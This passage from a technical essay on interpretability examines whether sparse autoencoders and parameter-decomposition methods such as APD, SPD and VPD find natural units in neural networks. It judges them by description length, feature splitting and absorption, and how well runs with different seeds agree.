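So compression alone does not favour or oppose splitting. The preference comes from independent additivity, the requirement that each latent make sense on its own, which led Ayonrinde and colleagues to encode each latent separately. The sum of the separate entropies exceeds the joint entropy by an amount that measures how well the latents predict one another. Since the joint entropy is the same for both dictionaries, choosing the smaller sum means choosing the dictionary whose latents are closer to independent. Independence may well be a good property for an explanation, since latents that vary independently are easier to study one at a time, but the analyst has to supply this assumption about what makes a description readable.

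Favouring sparsity can also give odd results in some simple cases. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate composition, in which an SAE merges distinct features into one latent. A small dictionary has six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Most people would want the six, but the nine are sparser because each coloured shape activates one latent instead of two.

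Description length doesn't help here, because the answer depends on which latents the sender may encode together. Suppose that every input shows one shape in one colour, and all nine combinations are equally common, so that colour and shape are independent. If each latent is coded separately, the six latents for individual colours and shapes take $6\,H(1/3) = 5.51$ bits, and the nine for combinations take $9\,H(1/9) = 4.53$. The nine need fewer bits because separate coding can't exploit the fact that a blue shape is never also red. If the sender may instead treat colour as one choice among three, and shape as another, the six latents take $2\log_2 3 = 3.17$ bits, the same as naming one combination out of nine. Neither paper makes this calculation, but it is a problem for the claim that counting bits prevents unwanted splitting.

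### Animals, birds and holes

The exception to separate coding is a tree of latents, in which the sender reports "bird" only if "animal" is on. This takes

$$DL^{\text{tree}} = H(p_{\text{animal}})+p_{\text{animal}}\,H\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bird}}}{p_{\text{animal}}}\right)$$

bits. A conventional SAE would instead have a "bird" latent and a "generic animal" latent that is off for birds. There is also a third option, with a "bird" latent and an "animal" latent that is on for every animal, which the sender encodes separately. If animals appear in 25% of inputs and birds in 5%, the costs are as follows.

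| Latents and code | $L_0$ | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Generic animal and bird, coded separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| All animals and bird, coded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| All animals, with bird sent only if there is an animal | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The tree code is never longer than separate codes for the latents. Each input contains no animal, a bird, or some other animal, and the tree code's length equals the entropy of that three-way choice, so it is already the ideal joint code. Separate codes can match it only if one of the latents is never on. The saving can be small, and in this example it is 1.6%. The tree is less sparse than the generic-animal dictionary, so training for sparsity would never find it. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to have dictionaries learn hierarchies of this sort, and it also treats splitting and composition as separate problems.

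Without the tree, the latent that is on for all animals has the longest code of the three options, and the same holds for any parent feature present on at most half of the inputs. Separate coding therefore favors an "animal" latent that stays off for birds. Sparsity favors it too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs learn such latents. They trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic data with four features. When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature, present 5% of the time, could occur only together with another that was present 25% of the time, the broader latent stopped activating whenever the narrower one did, and the narrower latent's direction also contained the broader feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the training loss in this setting.

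Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One SAE latent seems to detect tokens that start with "S", but it stays off for the token "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much less likely to give the right first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

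Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think they underestimated it, because their measure counts only cases in which one latent takes over and the main latents do not activate at all. Anyone who looks only at the inputs that activate the "S" latent will see a clean concept and miss the exceptions. Using bits instead of sparsity as the criterion gives no reason to expect fewer of these exceptions unless the code also includes the hierarchy.

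### What a larger dictionary adds

If features had a natural size, an SAE of some width should find all of them, and a larger SAE should add nothing important. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, whose widths double from 768 to 98,304.

Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called the latent novel if the highest similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it was above 0.7. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE tends to reduce its error, so the latent must carry information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding a reconstruction latent tends to increase the error, because the smaller SAE already represents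 most of that information and the reconstruction then includes it twice. A reconstruction latent therefore has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Of the latents in the 1,536-wide SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-wide one, and adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no close match in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues could move gradually from each width to the next, up to 12,288, by adding novel latents and swapping the others in groups. Every doubling reduced the error, by 18% the first time and 6% the last, so no width was complete.

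The similarity threshold is a judgement call. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the value that separated helpful latents from redundant ones was 0.4 instead of 0.7. The exact number of novel latents is therefore hard to interpret, but the fall in error doesn't depend on how the latents are labelled.

Some reconstruction latents had several counterparts in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would. To see whether large dictionaries contain many such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs, and it represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

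The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When a language model was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent out of five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, though the test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. The meta-SAE describes a direction of 768 numbers with about four addresses and four values, which takes some 73 bits at 7 bits per value, but it explains only 55% of the variance in the directions. So the large dictionary has considerable internal structure, but combinations of coarser units account for only part of the dictionary.

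Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task. They didn't measure description length, so their results don't rule out some width having the shortest description at a given error, as one did on MNIST. But a dictionary chosen that way could still lack features that a larger one has, and its latents could break down into parts.

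### Same width, different dictionaries

Agreeing on a width would not settle the units, because an SAE starts from random weights and a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same text in the same order. They paired up the latents to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner. Only 42% were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two seeds shared 30%.

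The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other seed had no similar latent.

These figures depend a lot on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Their SAEs used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirm that such SAEs agree more than the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Longer training also increased the overlap, but greater width reduced it. If larger dictionaries were converging on a true list of features, we would expect the overlap to increase with width.

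Two SAEs with the same width, sparsity and error have nearly the same description length by the simple estimate, whatever their latents mean. We can therefore use bit counts to choose a dictionary's size, but not to choose between dictionaries that match on all three measures.

The disagreement may be less serious than the percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on a layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, under a looser definition of a match that compares only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. Removing unstable ones barely changed either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four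 times as many to compensate for their lower activation frequency. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capitals and punctuation.

Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, together they occupied similar regions of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region but divide it along different axes. This fits their synthetic experiment, in which SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features that generated it. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the unstable latents effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and two regions of that size overlap a good deal by chance. Still, the region isn't arbitrary, since a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE did about as well on another.

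If this is right, some parts of the description reflect the network (the stable latents and the shared region), while the choice of axes is arbitrary. Pooling latents from several runs may help to separate the two. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the latents that reappeared most often, and the resulting dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and, after brief further training, nearly as accurate.

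### Features with no natural number of parts

If some features are continuous, we should expect arbitrary axes. The day of the year, for instance, could lie on a circle, with 31 December next to 1 January. Researchers call such a feature a manifold. A circle spans two dimensions, so a few latents can reconstruct any point on it, but a wider dictionary can cover it with many latents, each for a short arc.

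Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the SAE tiled the circle more finely, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents. They worry that a large SAE will use its latents to tile common manifolds and never represent rarer features.

They model this as the allocation of an SAE's $N$ latents among features. The $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and assigning $n$ latents to a feature reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that rare features are very rare, and a small $\beta$ means that tiling a feature with more latents keeps reducing its loss slowly for a long time. If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it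 grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the fraction of latents that discover new features shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured $\beta$ at about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. But when they also let the points vary in their distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension and didn't tile. Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less certain. In public SAEs for Gemma, activation frequencies fell off with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition, though, that exponent should be $1+\alpha$, which would make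 $\alpha$ negative and remove the problem. They also warn that latent frequencies may not match feature frequencies.

Counting bits doesn't determine how many latents a circle should have either. Suppose the receiver needs to know the position to one part in 64, which takes 6 bits. With 4 arcs, the sender uses 2 bits to name the arc and 4 for the position within it. With 16 arcs, the sender uses 4 bits for the arc and 2 for the position. A finer dictionary therefore uses more bits to name the arc and fewer to give the position, and the total stays the same. If the sender encodes each arc's latent separately, the totals are 7.2 and 7.4 bits, a difference too small to favor either dictionary. The shortest option is to treat the circle as one unit with two coordinates, like the blocks of directions that Fel and colleagues used for an image model.

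### Keeping several sizes at once

If no single width is right, one response is not to choose. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed an SAE that contains smaller SAEs inside it, like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order. For a list of sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, the training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on:

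$$\sum_{m} \lVert x-\hat x_{1:m}\rVert^2 .$$

This removes the incentive for absorption. In an ordinary SAE trained on children's stories, a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Sue" stopped responding to "Lily" once a wider dictionary included a "Lily" latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "Lily" without the later latents, so its general latent must keep responding to the name. The later latents can then add what is specific to "Lily". On synthetic data whose features formed a tree, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the parent and child features, while an ordinary SAE learned parent latents that failed to fire for some of their children.

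The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B and a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, which contained four smaller nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 latents. At 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary SAE, and was better at removing a chosen concept without disturbing others. In a comparison using somewhat smaller dictionaries, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka SAE's directions, compared with 55% for the ordinary SAE, so the Matryoshka SAE's latents had less in common with one another. Ordinary SAEs often got worse on these tests as they grew, while Matryoshka SAEs mostly improved or stayed the same.

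The Matryoshka SAE had modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions worsened about as much as with an ordinary SAE, at least when more latents were active. In small models trained only on board games, where researchers know what the features should be, the method brought no clear benefit and did slightly worse when many latents were active.

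The Matryoshka SAE is a slightly worse description by the simple bit count. Both SAEs have the same width and the same number of active latents, so at 7 bits per value each uses about $40\times(7+16) = 920$ bits per token, but the Matryoshka SAE has the larger error. A code that exploited the hierarchy, as the tree code does for animals and birds, might reverse the ranking. Bussmann and colleagues didn't measure description length, so their results don't show whether it would.

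The nested dictionaries also don't reveal which sizes are natural, because researchers choose the sizes in advance. Bussmann and colleagues settled on five sizes as a reasonable balance. With three, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the latents became harder to interpret. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. Another option is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues report less splitting among pieces of the weights than among the latents of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate what a layer computes.

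## What changes when the weights are described instead of the activations?

Nothing in a network limits how many latents a sparse dictionary can use to reconstruct its activations, so wider dictionaries keep splitting features. Describing the weights leaves less freedom, because a trained network has a fixed set of them. If the parts of a description must add up to the network's weight matrices, adding a part changes what the others must contain.

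Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a method on this constraint. They write all the weights of a network as one vector $\theta$ and look for parameter components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each a vector of the same length, that sum to $\theta$. In their example, the fact that the sky is blue may be spread over many neurons and several layers of a network, but they expect a single direction in the space of weights to hold it. When an input makes the network use the fact, changing the weights along that direction changes the output. For any other input, removing that part of the weights would have no effect.

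For each input, the sender only has to report the components that the network uses. Suppose first that every component is a rank-one matrix. If $L_0$ of the $C$ components matter, and the sender gives each of those an address and an $\alpha$-bit number for how much it matters, the description is $L_0(\alpha+\log_2 C)$ bits long. The estimate for sparse autoencoders has the same form, with latents in place of components.

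Larger components can save addresses. Two rank-one matrices that always work together take $2\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits as separate components, but only $\log_2 C+2\alpha$ as one component of rank two. The general formula is

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\text{ active on }x}\Bigl(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Bigr),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. Braun and colleagues call this the mechanistic description length. They also point out that $\alpha$ controls the resolution. At $\alpha=0$ only addresses cost anything, so the cheapest decomposition is a single component that contains the whole network. As $\alpha$ grows, merging saves less and less by comparison, and in the limit every component has rank one.

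Braun and colleagues' first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the most influential ones, and trains those to reproduce the output by themselves. They tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network represented five features in two dimensions. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, can find at most two parts in this case. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns of the weight matrix, although its columns were about 10% too short. In another network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and APD found a component for each function, though some components also did part of a second function's work. But the method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its training settings, and they considered it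 suitable only for toy models.

### Four requirements

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper method, known as SPD, and recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a small language model and named the result adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They ask four things of the parts:

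1. The parts sum to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. On each input, one can remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each part is simple.

SPD and VPD get much of their simplicity from dividing each weight matrix into rank-one matrices $u_c v_c^\top$, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $v_c$ and scales $u_c$ by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so these methods can represent mechanisms in superposition. VPD adds a leftover matrix for whatever the subcomponents miss, so that the sum equals the original weights exactly. Training keeps this leftover small, and VPD always classes it as unneeded.

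SPD and VPD train a second network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters for a given input. This network gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, and in VPD it does so separately for each position in the text. The methods then run the original network with each subcomponent multiplied by a mask, a number between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ therefore stays at full strength, while one with $g=0$ can have any strength from zero to full. One part of the training loss penalises changes in the output under these masks, and another pushes the importances towards zero. The second network is therefore trained to give a subcomponent low importance only if removing it has little effect on the output.

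SPD draws its masks at random between $g$ and 1. VPD does this too, but it also runs an optimiser that searches for the masks that damage the output most.

### A separate part for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample why the third requirement is needed. The simpler test of removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same isn't enough.

For every input $x$ in the training data, one could construct a low-rank part $\theta_x$ that produces the network's output on $x$ when used alone, and give it importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. One last part, equal to the original weights minus all the $\theta_x$, has importance 0 everywhere. The parts then sum exactly to the network's weights, each input needs only one low-rank part, and the output is perfect when all the others are off. Yet one could construct every $\theta_x$ without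 looking inside the network, and together they amount to a lookup table of its outputs.

The table fails when some of the unneeded parts stay on. If $\theta_x$ for the current input and $\theta_{x'}$ for another input are both active, the network runs on the sum of two unrelated sets of weights, and there is no reason to expect the right output. Under the third requirement, the output would have to stay correct for every combination of other inputs' parts. Real mechanisms can pass this test because the network always runs with all of them present.

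The same reasoning counts against milder splitting. Suppose two subcomponents are enough to implement a mechanism, but a decomposition replaces them with many narrow ones, each aligned with the activations from a different context. On each input, one narrow subcomponent would be enough if the rest were off. But with random masks, many of the others are partly on, and together they make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

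Bushnaq and colleagues, like Ayonrinde and colleagues, leave the dictionary out when they count bits. By their count, a table with one rank-one part for each of 300 million inputs would need only a 28-bit address and a single part per input. The third requirement excludes this table, but it is a condition on fidelity, not length.

Braun and colleagues had already noticed a version of the problem, in which a decomposition consists of expert networks unrelated to the original, plus a remainder that makes the parts sum to the original weights. They proposed the same strict condition, but APD could only estimate from gradients whether a decomposition met it. SPD tests the condition by sampling, and VPD searches for violations.

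Sampling random masks misses violations because the errors tend to cancel. Suppose 10,000 unneeded pieces each disturb the output slightly, half of them upwards and half downwards. Under random masks, the total disturbance is about 100 times that of a single piece. An adversary who removes every downward piece and keeps the rest can make it about 5,000 times. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without the adversary had masks that made the network's predictions worse than random predictions.

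### Why frequent use should cost more

A rank-one matrix can still take part in more than one computation. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed along $v_c$ and the other when they pointed against it. Penalising causal importance does not favour splitting such a subcomponent. If it matters at 1,000 positions, 500 for each computation, the total is 1,000 whether or not the method splits it.

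VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. The argument for this penalty starts from how precisely the sender must specify the subcomponent.

With $b$ bits per number, rounding shifts a subcomponent by a distance of about $\delta=a_1 2^{-b}$, for some constant $a_1$. Assume that the shift does nothing where the subcomponent is unimportant, and that at each position where it is important, the KL divergence from the original output rises by $a_2\delta^m$. If the subcomponent is important at $n$ positions, the total damage is $n\,a_2\delta^m$. Keeping this below a limit $\epsilon$ requires

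$$b>\frac1m\log_2 n+\frac1m\log_2\frac{a_2}{\epsilon}+\log_2 a_1 .$$

Only the first term depends on how often the subcomponent matters. Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify $m$, but KL divergence is smallest when two outputs agree, so for small errors it normally grows with the square of the shift, which gives $m=2$. A subcomponent that matters four times as often then needs one more bit per number.

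If the sender pays for those bits at every use, the cost of a subcomponent contains a term proportional to $n\log_2 n$. The penalty in VPD has this form:

$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),$$

where $s_c$ is roughly the number of positions in a batch of text at which subcomponent $c$ matters. The two-job subcomponent, with $s_c=1{,}000$, gets a penalty of 9,967. Two separate subcomponents with 500 uses each get 8,969 together, so splitting now pays. The third requirement is supposed to stop the splitting once each subcomponent does a single job.

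The argument depends on the sender including the numbers inside a subcomponent in the description of every input that uses it. If the sender instead transmits all subcomponents once, the precision of a subcomponent adds a number of bits that grows with $\log_2 n$, and two subcomponents take nearly twice as many bits as one, so keeping the two jobs together gives the shorter description. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error, and offer the derivation as a theoretical motivation for it.

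### How often must two parts coincide before they count as one?

A subcomponent lies in a single weight matrix, while a mechanism may involve several matrices or need more than one rank. Someone has to group the subcomponents into full components. SPD left this step to the user, and Bushnaq and colleagues do it by minimising a description length. For $k$ groups, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha r_i),$$

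where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which at least one member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank, meaning the number of subcomponents in it.

The two terms are for different recipients. One already has the list of groups and wants descriptions of a whole dataset, so the sender only needs $\log_2 k$ bits to name each active group. The other wants to understand a single input and has no list, so the sender must also transmit the contents of each active group, which takes more bits as the rank increases. A higher $\alpha$ gives the second recipient more weight.

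Consider two subcomponents that are each important at 1,000 positions, 900 of which they share. Merging them saves one address at each of the 900 shared positions. It also means that at the other 200 positions, where only one of them matters, the sender has to transmit both, which adds $200\alpha$. The merger lowers the cost if $900\log_2 k>200\alpha$. In general, if each is important on a fraction $q$ of the positions where the other is, they merge when

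$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

This ignores the slight drop in $\log_2 k$ when the number of groups falls by one. With about 10,000 subcomponents initially, $\log_2 k\approx13.3$, and the thresholds are as follows.

| How often the two coincide | They merge if $\alpha$ is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 99% | 660 |

The derivation counts a merged group as active whenever either member is, which gives 1,100 positions in the example. Bushnaq and colleagues define groups this way, and their published threshold is consistent only with this count. But their formula for the change in description length uses a count that they define elsewhere as the number of positions where both members are active, which would be 900. Read literally, the formula implies that merging two subcomponents of this kind would shorten the description even if they were never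 active together.

So $\alpha$ sets how fine-grained the description is, and the data don't determine its value. Interpreting it literally as a number of bits doesn't help much, because two readings fit the formula and lead to very different components. In APD's formula, $\alpha$ is the precision of one number that measures how much a component matters. At 7 bits, subcomponents would merge if they coincided slightly more than half the time. In the clustering cost, $\alpha$ stands for the contents of a subcomponent. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix contains 1,536 numbers, or 10,752 bits at the same precision, and two such pieces would have to coincide 99.94% of the time to merge.

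Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. They could understand most subcomponents without grouping them, and rarely used the clusters. Their algorithm also compares importances only at the same position in the text, so it would miss a mechanism whose parts act on different words.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

They decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They left its vocabulary tables alone and divided the other 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million numbers, into as many as 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At each position in a text, an average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

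The estimates in this paragraph are rough and aren't from the paper. Naming 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents, ignoring their order, takes about 1,440 bits. The receiver needs no activation values, because anyone who has the input and the subcomponents can compute them. But each subcomponent contains 1,536 numbers if it comes from an attention matrix and 3,840 if it comes from one of the matrices around the neurons. All 9,972 together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so writing them down may well take more space than the original 28 million weights. A person studying a single position has much less to look at, because the 205 active subcomponents contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% as many as the original matrices.

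VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms. Two penalise output errors, one under random masks and the other under adversarial masks. Two more penalise the number of important subcomponents and how often they are used, and the last penalises the size of the leftover matrix. VPD has no fixed tolerance for output error, so the weights on these terms determine how much accuracy it gives up to use one fewer subcomponent.

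The original network's prediction loss is 2.71. With every subcomponent at full strength and no leftover matrix, the loss is 2.72, so the sum of the subcomponents is very close to the original weights. The loss rises to 2.84 with random masks, 2.94 when only subcomponents with an importance above zero remain, and 3.02 when only those above 0.5 remain. These differences are larger than they look, because the original network reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation. Bushnaq and colleagues also compare the decomposition with transcoders on fidelity and readability, with mixed results.

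Results were worse on the adversarial test, in which an optimiser adjusts the masks of the subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant. The damage depends on how long the optimiser runs.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has found a combination of supposedly irrelevant changes that is far more harmful than replacing the network with uniform guessing.

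The decomposition therefore meets the third requirement for typical removals but not for the worst ones. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and expect better training to help, though they argue that no decomposition should have to be completely robust. A network in superposition can contain more circuits than neurons, and the idle circuits add a little noise to one another. This noise normally cancels, but an adversary can ruin the output by keeping only the idle circuits whose noise points the same way, even if the decomposition identified every circuit correctly. In their evaluation, they therefore make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in one text.

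They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals someone would want to make. In effect, the analyst must choose the adversary's strength as another tolerance. This choice also affects the lookup-table argument, since a decomposition is protected against disguised tables only to the extent that it passes the test.

### A stable number of parts

Giving VPD more capacity barely changed how many subcomponents it used, which suggests that it doesn't split features as dictionaries do. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the capacity of the main decomposition, and all four runs ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents, at about the same sparsity and accuracy. When they enlarged transcoders from roughly 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion. They report the same pattern for every other model they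 decomposed, including toy models and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

The run at normal capacity is the main decomposition, which had 9,972 live subcomponents by the earlier count. The lower figure comes from a different cut-off, which counts a subcomponent as live if it activates at least once in a million tokens. Whether nearly a third of the subcomponents count as live therefore depends on the cut-off. Bushnaq and colleagues find that very weak activations make it hard to choose one.

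The plateau is still the best evidence that a decomposition can stop getting finer by itself. The dictionaries in the earlier experiments all kept getting finer as they got wider. The plateau also removes one of the analyst's choices, since any sufficiently large capacity gives about the same count.

Even the smallest of the four runs had room for 19,456 subcomponents, nearly three times as many as it used, so the experiment shows that VPD leaves spare capacity unused under one set of penalties. Different penalties could change where the number of subcomponents used levels off. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a weak frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each respond to several things, and that too strong a penalty on importance makes the decomposition collapse. SPD also sometimes split subcomponents needlessly when the importance penalty was too high. The team traced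 most of this splitting to a technical fault that let masks become negative, and fixed it in VPD. Varying the penalties as well as the capacity would show how much the plateau depends on the network rather than the penalties.

They also checked for splitting more directly by counting, for each latent or subcomponent in a smaller decomposition, how many in a larger one wrote in a similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.5). In the smaller of two transcoders, 57% of latents had more than one match, compared with only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest. However, VPD runs of different sizes resembled one another less in general, and a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit. The low figure could therefore reflect either an absence of splitting or two decompositions with little in common.

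### Different parts from different seeds

Training VPD again with a different random seed shows more directly whether it finds the same parts. For each subcomponent in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar one in another run, then averaged these similarities. They did the same for ordinary transcoders and for cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
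|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions $u_c$ | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions $v_c$ | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD, components after clustering | 0.32 |
| Transcoders trained on the network's final output | 0.44 (ordinary), 0.35 (cross-layer) |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 (ordinary), 0.61 (cross-layer) |

Before training, the similarity between runs is about 0.13 for VPD's directions and 0.01 for its rank-one matrices, so the trained runs agree far more than by chance. The value for whole matrices is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. If both directions match at 0.53, the matrices match at only 0.28. Even so, a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run, and the usual kind of transcoder is much more consistent.

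One possible harmless explanation is that different seeds split the same mechanism in different ways. If a mechanism has rank two and the network always uses it as a whole, it can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest something similar for unstable SAE latents, which seemed to divide the same region along different axes. If this explanation is right, clustering should raise the similarity substantially, because the merged component is the same matrix however it is divided. Clustering raises it only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because nobody tuned the clustering and a poor choice of $\alpha$ could have merged the wrong subcomponents.

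Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They think a network may have many equally good decompositions rather than one true set of mechanisms, and they care more about mechanistic faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. But a level of description must specify which units it uses as well as how many. The experiments show that the number of units is fairly stable across seeds, given the penalties and the cut-off, but they don't show that the units themselves are the same.

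### Short parameters and short computations

All of these counts measure the parameters that a network uses on an input. Researchers want to understand the computation, which includes the nonlinear steps between the weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the description length of the parameters used is only a proxy for the description length of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their rank limit and frequency penalty each address one way a subcomponent can be complicated, and they see no reason to think these choices are the best possible.

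Braun and colleagues describe a further drawback of rank. Rank is a property of a matrix, and the architecture determines which weights share a matrix. If one network performs a computation within a single layer and another spreads essentially the same computation over several, the second may have a higher total rank and thus a longer description. They would prefer a measure that doesn't change when the same algorithm is laid out differently, but they offer only a speculative candidate.

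The count also omits interactions between subcomponents. Two subcomponents may write to the same neurons, and a neuron's response to their sum generally isn't the sum of its responses to each. A list of the 205 active subcomponents doesn't show how they combine at those neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but they point out that such a graph alone isn't enough to compute the network's output.

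The ten rank-one matrices that describe the last step of the modular addition network leave out how the neurons turn sines and cosines into products. We would have to count the bits for the whole computation to know whether an explanation that includes the neurons is still short.

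## How is an explanation of a whole computation scored for size and fidelity?

One way to score an explanation of a whole computation is by how much work it saves. Without an explanation, the only way to learn a network's accuracy across all inputs is to run it on each one. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of those runs.

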